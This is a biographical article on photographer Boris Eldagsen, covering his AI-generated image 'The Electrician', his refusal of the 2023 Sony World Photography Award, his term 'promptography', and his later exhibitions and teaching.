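According to Orato's *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award* (2024), the first prompt asked for a close-up of two faces from 1940. The exact words are uncertain, because Orato turned an interview into a first-person text more than a year later. Eldagsen had complained to ProfiFoto that DALL-E 2 was bad at realistic scenes other than close-ups and portraits. It also produced only square images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Starting with a close-up made sense because he could get two convincing faces first and then add the rest of the scene around them.

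He told Foster that the image took 20 stages. If a stage is the same as a re-edit, that is at the low end of the 20 to 40 re-edits he reports for the series as a whole. He told Scientific American that an image could take days, and Falmouth University gives a maximum of three weeks.

The date of the picture is also a little uncertain. Eldagsen told Matthews (2023), in *The AI Revolution*, that it was from August 2022, but told Scientific American that it was from early September. DALL·E's outpainting feature launched on 31 August, the day Boing Boing published *DALL·E's new outpainting feature extends images* (2022). Before then, users who wanted a larger picture had to stitch sections together by hand in a program like Photoshop. Eldagsen most likely began the picture in late August and extended it in the first days of September. He had lost his first account by 22 August, so he presumably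 finished the picture on his new one.

Someone who knows where to look can see the joins. Eldagsen told Scientific American that outpainting made the left side too yellow and turned the right side black and white. The fingers and part of an arm are also wrong.

In a statement dated 14 March 2023 in *Sony World Photography Awards 2023*, Eldagsen (2023) calls his work with generators a co-creation "in which I am the director". The many rounds of choosing and correcting behind *The Electrician* support this, but he did not plan the whole picture. In August 2022 he had told ProfiFoto that one must visualise an image before describing it. After making *The Electrician*, he said that the best images are those "you didn't have in your mind before". The later description fits the picture's 20 stages of trial and error much better.

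All of this technology dates from 2022. By July 2023 Eldagsen thought DALL-E 2's pictures looked "crappy", but he kept it for teaching because it exposed weak prompts, whereas Midjourney would have turned them into slick pictures. In March 2025 he named Flux, Midjourney and Magnific as the tools that excited him. EMOP Berlin's *Mix it, Baby! Image-based Generation of AI Images* (2025) announced his workshop, which centred on Midjourney and on making new images from existing ones. The Singapore International Photography Festival's *Visual Direction through Language* lists Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5 Pro and ChatGPT Image 2, among others, for his more recent masterclass there.

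### Talks and workshops

Eldagsen became a speaker on AI within about three months. In September 2022 he was still helping at other people's talks. He had offered to host the livestream for a series of seven evenings on art and digital technology, but the programme, Arts Club Berlin's *Kunst oder Künstlich?* (Art or Artificial?, 2022), does not list him as a speaker. By mid-November he had given a presentation at the photopia fair in Hamburg, and on 4 December he was due to lecture at the DFA's conference in the Deichtorhallen. Invitations led to more invitations, and he told Matthews he had never planned to become an expert.

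Eldagsen seems to have made one of his demonstrations sound more successful when he described it again. For the BFF, an association of freelance photographers, he put together a series of pictures in which only one was a real photograph by a member. In November he told Kühle that the viewers "were not always correct" about which one it was. A few months later he told digit! that very few people in a BFF test with car pictures could tell the photographs from the generated images. These may have been two separate tests, and he gives no figures for either.

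He was offering workshops by the end of 2022, as the host notes in *Interview with 'dieMotive'-Podcast*. In the March 2023 statement, Eldagsen claimed that no one in Germany had offered open online workshops on AI image generation before him.

Other people had taught image generation in Germany before him. *Synthesizing Meaning*, by laurajul, lists an April 2022 workshop at a university in Ravensburg that used VQGAN and CLIP, an older way of making images from text. Comic-Salon's *Comics und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) announced a masterclass for 17 June that covered DALL-E 2. Neither seems to have been an open online course, so his claim may be true for that kind of course, but he is the only source for it. His current FilmFreeway profile has the safer wording "one of the first".

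The craft he taught was mainly how to build a prompt. He breaks a prompt down into elements such as subject, perspective, lighting, colours and genre. He listed 11 when he spoke to Foster, up to 12 in July 2023 and 13 in B&H's *Fake Memories, Promptography, and Generative AI, with Boris Eldagsen* (2023), a podcast from that September. He told Foster that six of the 11 depend on technical and art-historical knowledge of photography. That was an attractive message for experienced photographers, who were also the most likely to book his workshops.

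### Jobs and fakes

In August 2022 Eldagsen already saw "more disadvantages than advantages socially, more advantages than disadvantages creatively" in AI image generators. He admitted that he could be relaxed about the competition because he did not earn his living from illustration, stock pictures or commercial photography. He expected AI to destroy those professions, and thought this was especially hard on the people in them because the programs had learned from their pictures.

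His favourite example was a 2019 job in which a client gave him a picture and asked for the same thing in green, on a budget of €1,500. In November 2022 he said that AI could do something similar for three cents. The comparison is lopsided because it sets a photographer's whole budget against the price of running the program once, and an image that needs 20 rounds of correction also takes somebody's time. But he was surely right that few clients would keep paying the old price for a simple variation of an existing picture. He told digit! that publishers were increasingly asking for his workshops, and guessed they wanted to save money.

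He also worried early about fakes. He told ProfiFoto that anyone could now produce a photograph of the Pope in a striptease bar, and that people would use such pictures as weapons. By the following spring, a generated picture of the Pope in a Balenciaga puffer jacket had become the standard example of a convincing fake. To test the danger, Eldagsen made variations of a real photograph from Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians. When Kühle asked whether trust in visual media would be lost, he answered, "It has to." He said that if people went on believing pictures, others would manipulate them. He expected little from the law, because he had learned from his years in social media that platforms are always a few steps behind the people who abuse them.

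Eldagsen changed his mind about which photographers AI threatened. In early 2023 he still thought that news and wedding photographers could "sit back and relax", because no machine would replace them in the foreseeable future. By April he was more concerned about photojournalism than about advertising. He told Foster that fake documentary pictures could bury the real ones, and he told Matthews that many photojournalists pay their bills with the kind of commercial work that AI was taking away.

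## The Sony prize, his refusal and his career since

In December 2022 Eldagsen entered *The Electrician* in the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition. He did not say how he had made it, because the rules allowed entrants to use "any device". Most of the detail about the next four months comes from a chronology he published on 18 April 2023, which quotes his emails with Creo, a company that works for the awards.

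Creo told Eldagsen on 13 January that he had reached the shortlist. He sent links to his website and Instagram account, and anyone who followed them could have worked out that the picture came from an image generator. Creo told him on 2 March that he had won. The next day he sent an email explaining his use of AI and suggesting a panel discussion. He told Foster that he had also offered to disqualify himself, though the parts of the email he published don't include that offer. Creo replied on 7 March that he could keep the award and did not mention a discussion.

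After Creo announced the winners on 14 March, its press officer, who knew only the name of the series, asked Eldagsen about the picture. Eldagsen sent him a statement about the AI process and again offered a discussion. Journalists who asked whether the picture was AI-generated received a general quotation from Scott Gray, head of the World Photography Organisation, which runs the awards. After Eldagsen made a third offer on 21 March, Creo proposed a written interview for its blog. He agreed but never received the questions.

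On 13 April he went on stage at the London ceremony without being invited to speak and refused the prize. By the next day the organisers had removed his picture from their website and exhibition.

In a reply quoted in Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards*, the organisation said it had known about the AI and had accepted the entry because of its correspondence with Eldagsen and "the warranties he provided". It also accused him of "deliberate attempts at misleading us". According to DW's *Photography award winner admits image was AI-generated* (2023), the organisers removed that accusation from their statement later the same day.

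Eldagsen chose which parts of the emails to publish, but the organisation's statement supports his main point, that he told it about the AI before he refused the prize. The accusation is fairer when applied to his original entry. He said on stage that he had applied "as a cheeky monkey" to test the competitions, so his silence about the AI in December was deliberate. The organisation did not specify the warranties, so that part of its case is hard to judge.

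In July 2023 Eldagsen told Falmouth University that he had heard of his selection in mid-February and had explained his method immediately. But in his chronology, he says he had told Creo nothing about AI by 22 February. The chronology is more reliable because he compiled it from the emails within a week of the ceremony.

### Three competitions

Starting in autumn 2022, Eldagsen entered the same image in three competitions to find out whether they were ready for AI images. He says he reached the final round in each. In an interview with the German outlet ReVue, quoted by Australian Photography, he said the organisers always "felt cheated, but didn't want to talk about it". He doesn't name the other two competitions there, so his account of them rests on his word.

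The Sony open competition had only one judge, Eric Schlosser, the art director of an art fair in Tbilisi. His choice alone would be weak evidence about photography competitions in general, but three final rounds are harder to attribute to one person's taste. Eldagsen told Foster that he had applied several times before with real photographs and had never been shortlisted. He suspected that the picture did well partly because its central figure is a beautiful woman.

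Sony may not have failed Eldagsen's test. The organisers kept *The Electrician* in the competition after he told them he had used AI, and they said the creative category was open to such work. But they had no rule requiring entrants to disclose AI-generated images, and they had no answer ready for journalists when such an image won.

Eldagsen probably didn't plan from the start to refuse the prize. On 14 March he wrote that he was "very happy" to have won and that he wanted award organisers to create separate competitions for AI-generated images. He turned the prize down only after trying for a month to get a public discussion.

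On stage he called *The Electrician* the first AI-generated image to win a prestigious international photography competition. That may be right, but an AI-generated image had already won a local competition earlier in 2023. A Sydney AI company had entered it in an Australian camera shop's contest as a publicity stunt.

He told Scientific American that he had expected a week of conversation among European photographers. Instead the story spread on Facebook, and the Guardian and the BBC reported it on 18 April. A Chinese photographer told him that a translation of his statement had received 50,000 clicks. Two years later he told Baki that about 90% of the feedback had been supportive, though he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

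### Promptography

Eldagsen argues that AI-generated images are a separate medium because they are made differently from photographs. He admits that a digital camera and an image generator both produce files that can be printed on the same paper. But a photograph begins when light reflected from an object reaches film, paper or a chip, usually through a lens. He told Falmouth University that later editing can involve "a lot of AI" without changing this. An image generator needs no object, light or person at a scene. He therefore wants museums, festivals and competitions to distinguish the "photo-like" from photography, so that they can write clear entry rules.

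The main objection is that photography has always absorbed new techniques. In the quotation that Creo sent to journalists, Gray described photography as "constantly adapting and evolving". The organisation said its creative category welcomed everything from cyanotypes and rayographs to "cutting-edge digital practices". A cyanotype is a blue print made by a nineteenth-century process. A rayograph is Man Ray's name for a picture made by laying objects on light-sensitive paper. Foster adds that Sony entered the camera market with digital photography, which people also disputed at the time.

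These examples support Eldagsen's argument more than the organisation's. An artist can make a cyanotype or a rayograph without a camera, but light still has to reach a sensitive surface, as it does in a digital camera. The examples also show that his wording is too narrow, because a rayograph records the light that objects block, not the light they reflect.

Pictures that are part photograph and part AI-generated are a bigger problem for him. If a photographer replaces half of a photograph with generated material, the picture still began with light, and Eldagsen doesn't say when it stops being a photograph. Some of his own pictures in TRAUMA PORN also combine the two, since they started as wartime photographs that he ran through an AI generator.

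Eldagsen says photographers now berate AI artists much as Baudelaire berated photographers when he called photography a refuge for failed painters. He thinks photography freed painters from having to produce likenesses, and that AI could free artists again. The comparison supports his case for treating AI images as a separate medium, because photography influenced painting without becoming a branch of it.

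Another of his distinctions, that photography engages with the outside world while promptography looks inward, is much weaker. He draws it in *The photography of the future is what AI leaves behind*, an interview published by the Berlin gallery Expanded Art. But he had spent years saying that his own photographs never documented what was in front of the lens, so THE POEMS would hardly count as photography by this standard.

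He has also become firmer in separating AI-generated images from photography. In 2023 he told Scientific American that he didn't know whether promptography and photography belonged in the same museum, gallery or competition, although he had just said on stage that they should not compete. In 2025 he told Baki that AI-generated images were "a completely separate art form".

### Who coined the word

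On 19 April 2023 Eldagsen wrote that the Peruvian photographer Christian Vinces had come up with the term "promptography" on Facebook the weekend before, and that they had then found it already in use as a hashtag. Others had suggested "syntography", but it reminded Eldagsen of the synthetic clothes and synth-pop of his youth, and it left out the role of text. He also liked "promptography" because it could cover images that look like drawings, paintings or 3D models.

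In March 2025 he told Baki that he had coined the term "promptography". The earlier account is almost certainly right, because he wrote it within days of the event and it credits someone else. Baki interviewed him in writing, so a mishearing can't explain the change. He may have used "coined" loosely to mean that he had made the word popular, since galleries now routinely present it as his. Noorderlicht's *Blind Looking for a Mirror / Introspections / Neverending Stories*, for example, describes "the discipline he calls 'promptography'".

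The word "promptography" fits the practice less well than it did in 2023. Eldagsen told Baki that most people now generate pictures from reference images. A reference image can be part of a prompt, but the link with written text, which he had liked about the name, is weaker.

### Exhibitions of generated work

Eldagsen's exhibition list has four entries for 2022, 14 for 2023, 17 for 2024 and 25 for 2025. That puts him back at the level of his busiest years as a photographer, although several of the 2025 entries are AI film festivals that lasted at most a few days, and two are exhibitions he curated.

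Galleries responded quickly to the refusal. "Monochromatic", a show at the Ravestijn Gallery in Amsterdam that included him, opened 16 days after the ceremony. Later venues included the California Museum of Photography, the Bangkok Art and Culture Centre and the ELEKTRA digital art biennial in Montréal. His exhibition list for January 2025 includes "Sora Selects", a New York screening organised by OpenAI, which makes the video generator Sora. The fame from the prize surely helped, but curators were also looking for AI art in these years, so the list can't show how much of the increase in his exhibitions came from the refusal.

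Some of the new work stays close to his old themes. For "Pixel Perceptions" in Groningen, which opened in October 2024, he showed *Introspections*, images meant to make viewers ask themselves what feelings and memories the work evokes. He had asked the same of viewers of THE POEMS. *Neverending Stories* consists of surreal video loops in the style of early black-and-white film. *Blind Looking for a Mirror* presents AI as a narcissistic mirror fed by the whole human subconscious.

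By 2025 he was also making work about what AI lacks. In *THIS IS NOT ART*, Eldagsen (2025) describes an installation of the same name with three videos, the *AI ART RANTS*, in which the writer Charles Bukowski, Vincent van Gogh and the punk movement "return" to complain about AI. He made the videos with AI, although he says he shares many of the complaints. The screens hang on wallpaper that shows people, animals and monsters drifting through space and laughing over fortune cookies. The slips from the cookies are pinned to the wallpaper and carry aphorisms about the difference between human and artificial creation.

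He showed it in Strasbourg in late 2025 and then at Meta.Morf, a biennale for art and technology in Trondheim, Norway. In *Agency in the Era of Automation* (2026), ArtScene Trondheim's critic describes five videos there. In one, an AI-generated Francis Bacon compares art to a scream and says that "to scream, you need a body". The critic found this video the most visceral, but compared the whole installation to a snake eating its own tail, because it attacks AI while depending on it completely.

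Eldagsen clearly intends that contradiction. The critic also asked why he brought back Van Gogh to express views that plenty of living people already hold, and that complaint is harder to answer. The critic noted, too, that most of the artists Eldagsen revives are white men.

### The 2026 exhibitions

His list has four exhibitions for 2026, and other sources confirm two of them. The first was a Berlin group show, "I've missed our conversations", which ran from 27 January to 12 March. Luma's event page for the opening lists him among the artists and records 95 attendees. The other show, in Trondheim, ran from 9 April to 31 May, although his list has it starting on 4 April.

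In Berlin he showed *I Like Emotions and Emotions Like Me: How to Explain AI to a Coyote*. The title refers to a 1974 performance in which the German artist Joseph Beuys shared a New York gallery with a live coyote. In *How did we get here?*, the curator's text for the exhibition, Meier (2026) explains that the piece deals with minor emotions such as doubt, boredom and shame. AI can produce the language of these emotions, but it has no body or lifetime in which to suffer their consequences.

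The Trondheim installation also included a video featuring Beuys. It goes through emotions in alphabetical order, starting with anxiety and boredom, between short AI-generated clips of Beuys and the coyote. In one clip, the coyote changes shape as Beuys lifts it, and he puts it on like a coat.

Eldagsen told Meier that people often perform an expression without feeling it. He said AI systems can generate emotional forms "without ever carrying their consequences". In 2023 he had stressed how much of the human mind AI had absorbed. He now emphasizes what it can't do, though the two ideas are compatible, since a program can learn how people express grief without grieving.

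The Zurich exhibition, "After the Algorithm" in March, appears only in his own list. The Budapest entry is more doubtful. He lists a show at Mai Manó House, a photography centre, from 2 September to 17 October. Mai Manó House's *Opening hours in August* (2026) announces exhibitions by Émile Zola, Nora Dumas and Mathias Depardon for those weeks, but none by Eldagsen. Its annual preview, *WHAT TO EXPECT IN 2026*, doesn't mention him either. The organisers may have moved or cancelled the show, or it may have been a smaller event the centre left out of its main programme.

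### Curating and teaching

Eldagsen curated two exhibitions in 2025. One, "RIVALS – Photography vs. Promptography", ran in Berlin in March as part of the European Month of Photography and put into practice the debate he had asked for in London. He told Baki that it was a toolbox for working out the strengths of each medium, including those that AI will not be able to replace.

In September he curated "PSYCHOPOMP!" for the opening of the Roger Ballen Centre for Photography in Johannesburg. A psychopomp is a mythical guide who leads souls to the afterlife. Eldagsen's current biography gives the subtitle as "AI images as an expression of the unconscious mind", which is also the theme of his photographs. He had worked for Ballen for six years by then, which is probably how he got the commission.

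Eldagsen seems to spend at least as much time teaching as making art. In *Stolen Creativity*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut apparently from 2024, he counts over 30 workshops, 60 lectures and 20 panel discussions in a year. According to his biography, he has taught hundreds of art directors, designers, photographers, picture editors and professors, and his partners include the academy of the advertising agency Jung von Matt and several regional agencies for the creative industries. He now teaches a course called "AI for Creatives" at LABASAD, a Barcelona school of art and design.

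The essay also sets out what he thinks the human contributes. He divides the process into prompt, generation and evaluation, and places the artist's knowledge and taste in the first and last steps. Then he uses a theory by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, who distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar things, as in Batman in the style of Barbie.
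- *Exploratory* creativity searches the possibilities within an existing set of rules.
- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves.

Eldagsen thinks AI can handle combination and exploration, and suggests that people concentrate on transformation. He offers little evidence for this division. He asked Björn Ommer, whose research group laid the groundwork for Stable Diffusion, whether AI could go beyond its training data, and Ommer was very sceptical. That was one expert's opinion in a fast-moving field, and it is often hard to say whether a new picture explores a style or transforms it. Eldagsen makes a more modest point when he compares AI image-making with chess, which is that people can get better at something by practising with a machine that beats them.

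Fotograf Contemporary's *Boris Eldagsen*, a profile from a Czech gallery that sells small prints of his for about €137, describes promptography as a method that deliberately undermines originality and an artist's "unique handwriting". However, Eldagsen told Baki that people who really know how to write prompts will stand out from the rest, which sounds more like a defence of personal style.

### Copyright, labels and photojournalism

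Eldagsen has become more critical of how companies train image generators. In April 2023 he told Foster that existing law still largely covered the collection of online images, and that the courts would decide about damages. He was more interested in users, who could feed other people's pictures into a generator without anyone being able to prove it. He called this ethically highly problematic but impossible to prevent. In 2025 he told Baki that many platforms had trained on copyrighted work without proper consent or payment, which he called "a major issue". He didn't name the platforms, and he still works with commercial generators.

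He also wants AI-generated images to be clearly labelled and photographs to be checked for AI alterations. His own competition entries were not labelled, though he can reply that he was testing whether anyone would ask. The test is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

Eldagsen thinks labels matter most in the news. In 2023 he told Scientific American that the press needed a system to mark pictures as authentic, manipulated or generated. He thought the public should help pay for checking them, but did not know how a state could do so without threatening the freedom of the press. He suggested to Foster a seal of approval for photojournalism, modelled on the World Press Photo Award, with common rules for all news media. He admitted that a seal could not stop the flood of fakes and could only help readers recognise the pictures that news organisations had checked.

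Eldagsen, whose own photography is mostly non-documentary, expects AI to replace many kinds of non-documentary photography. He thinks the work that requires a photographer to be there will remain.
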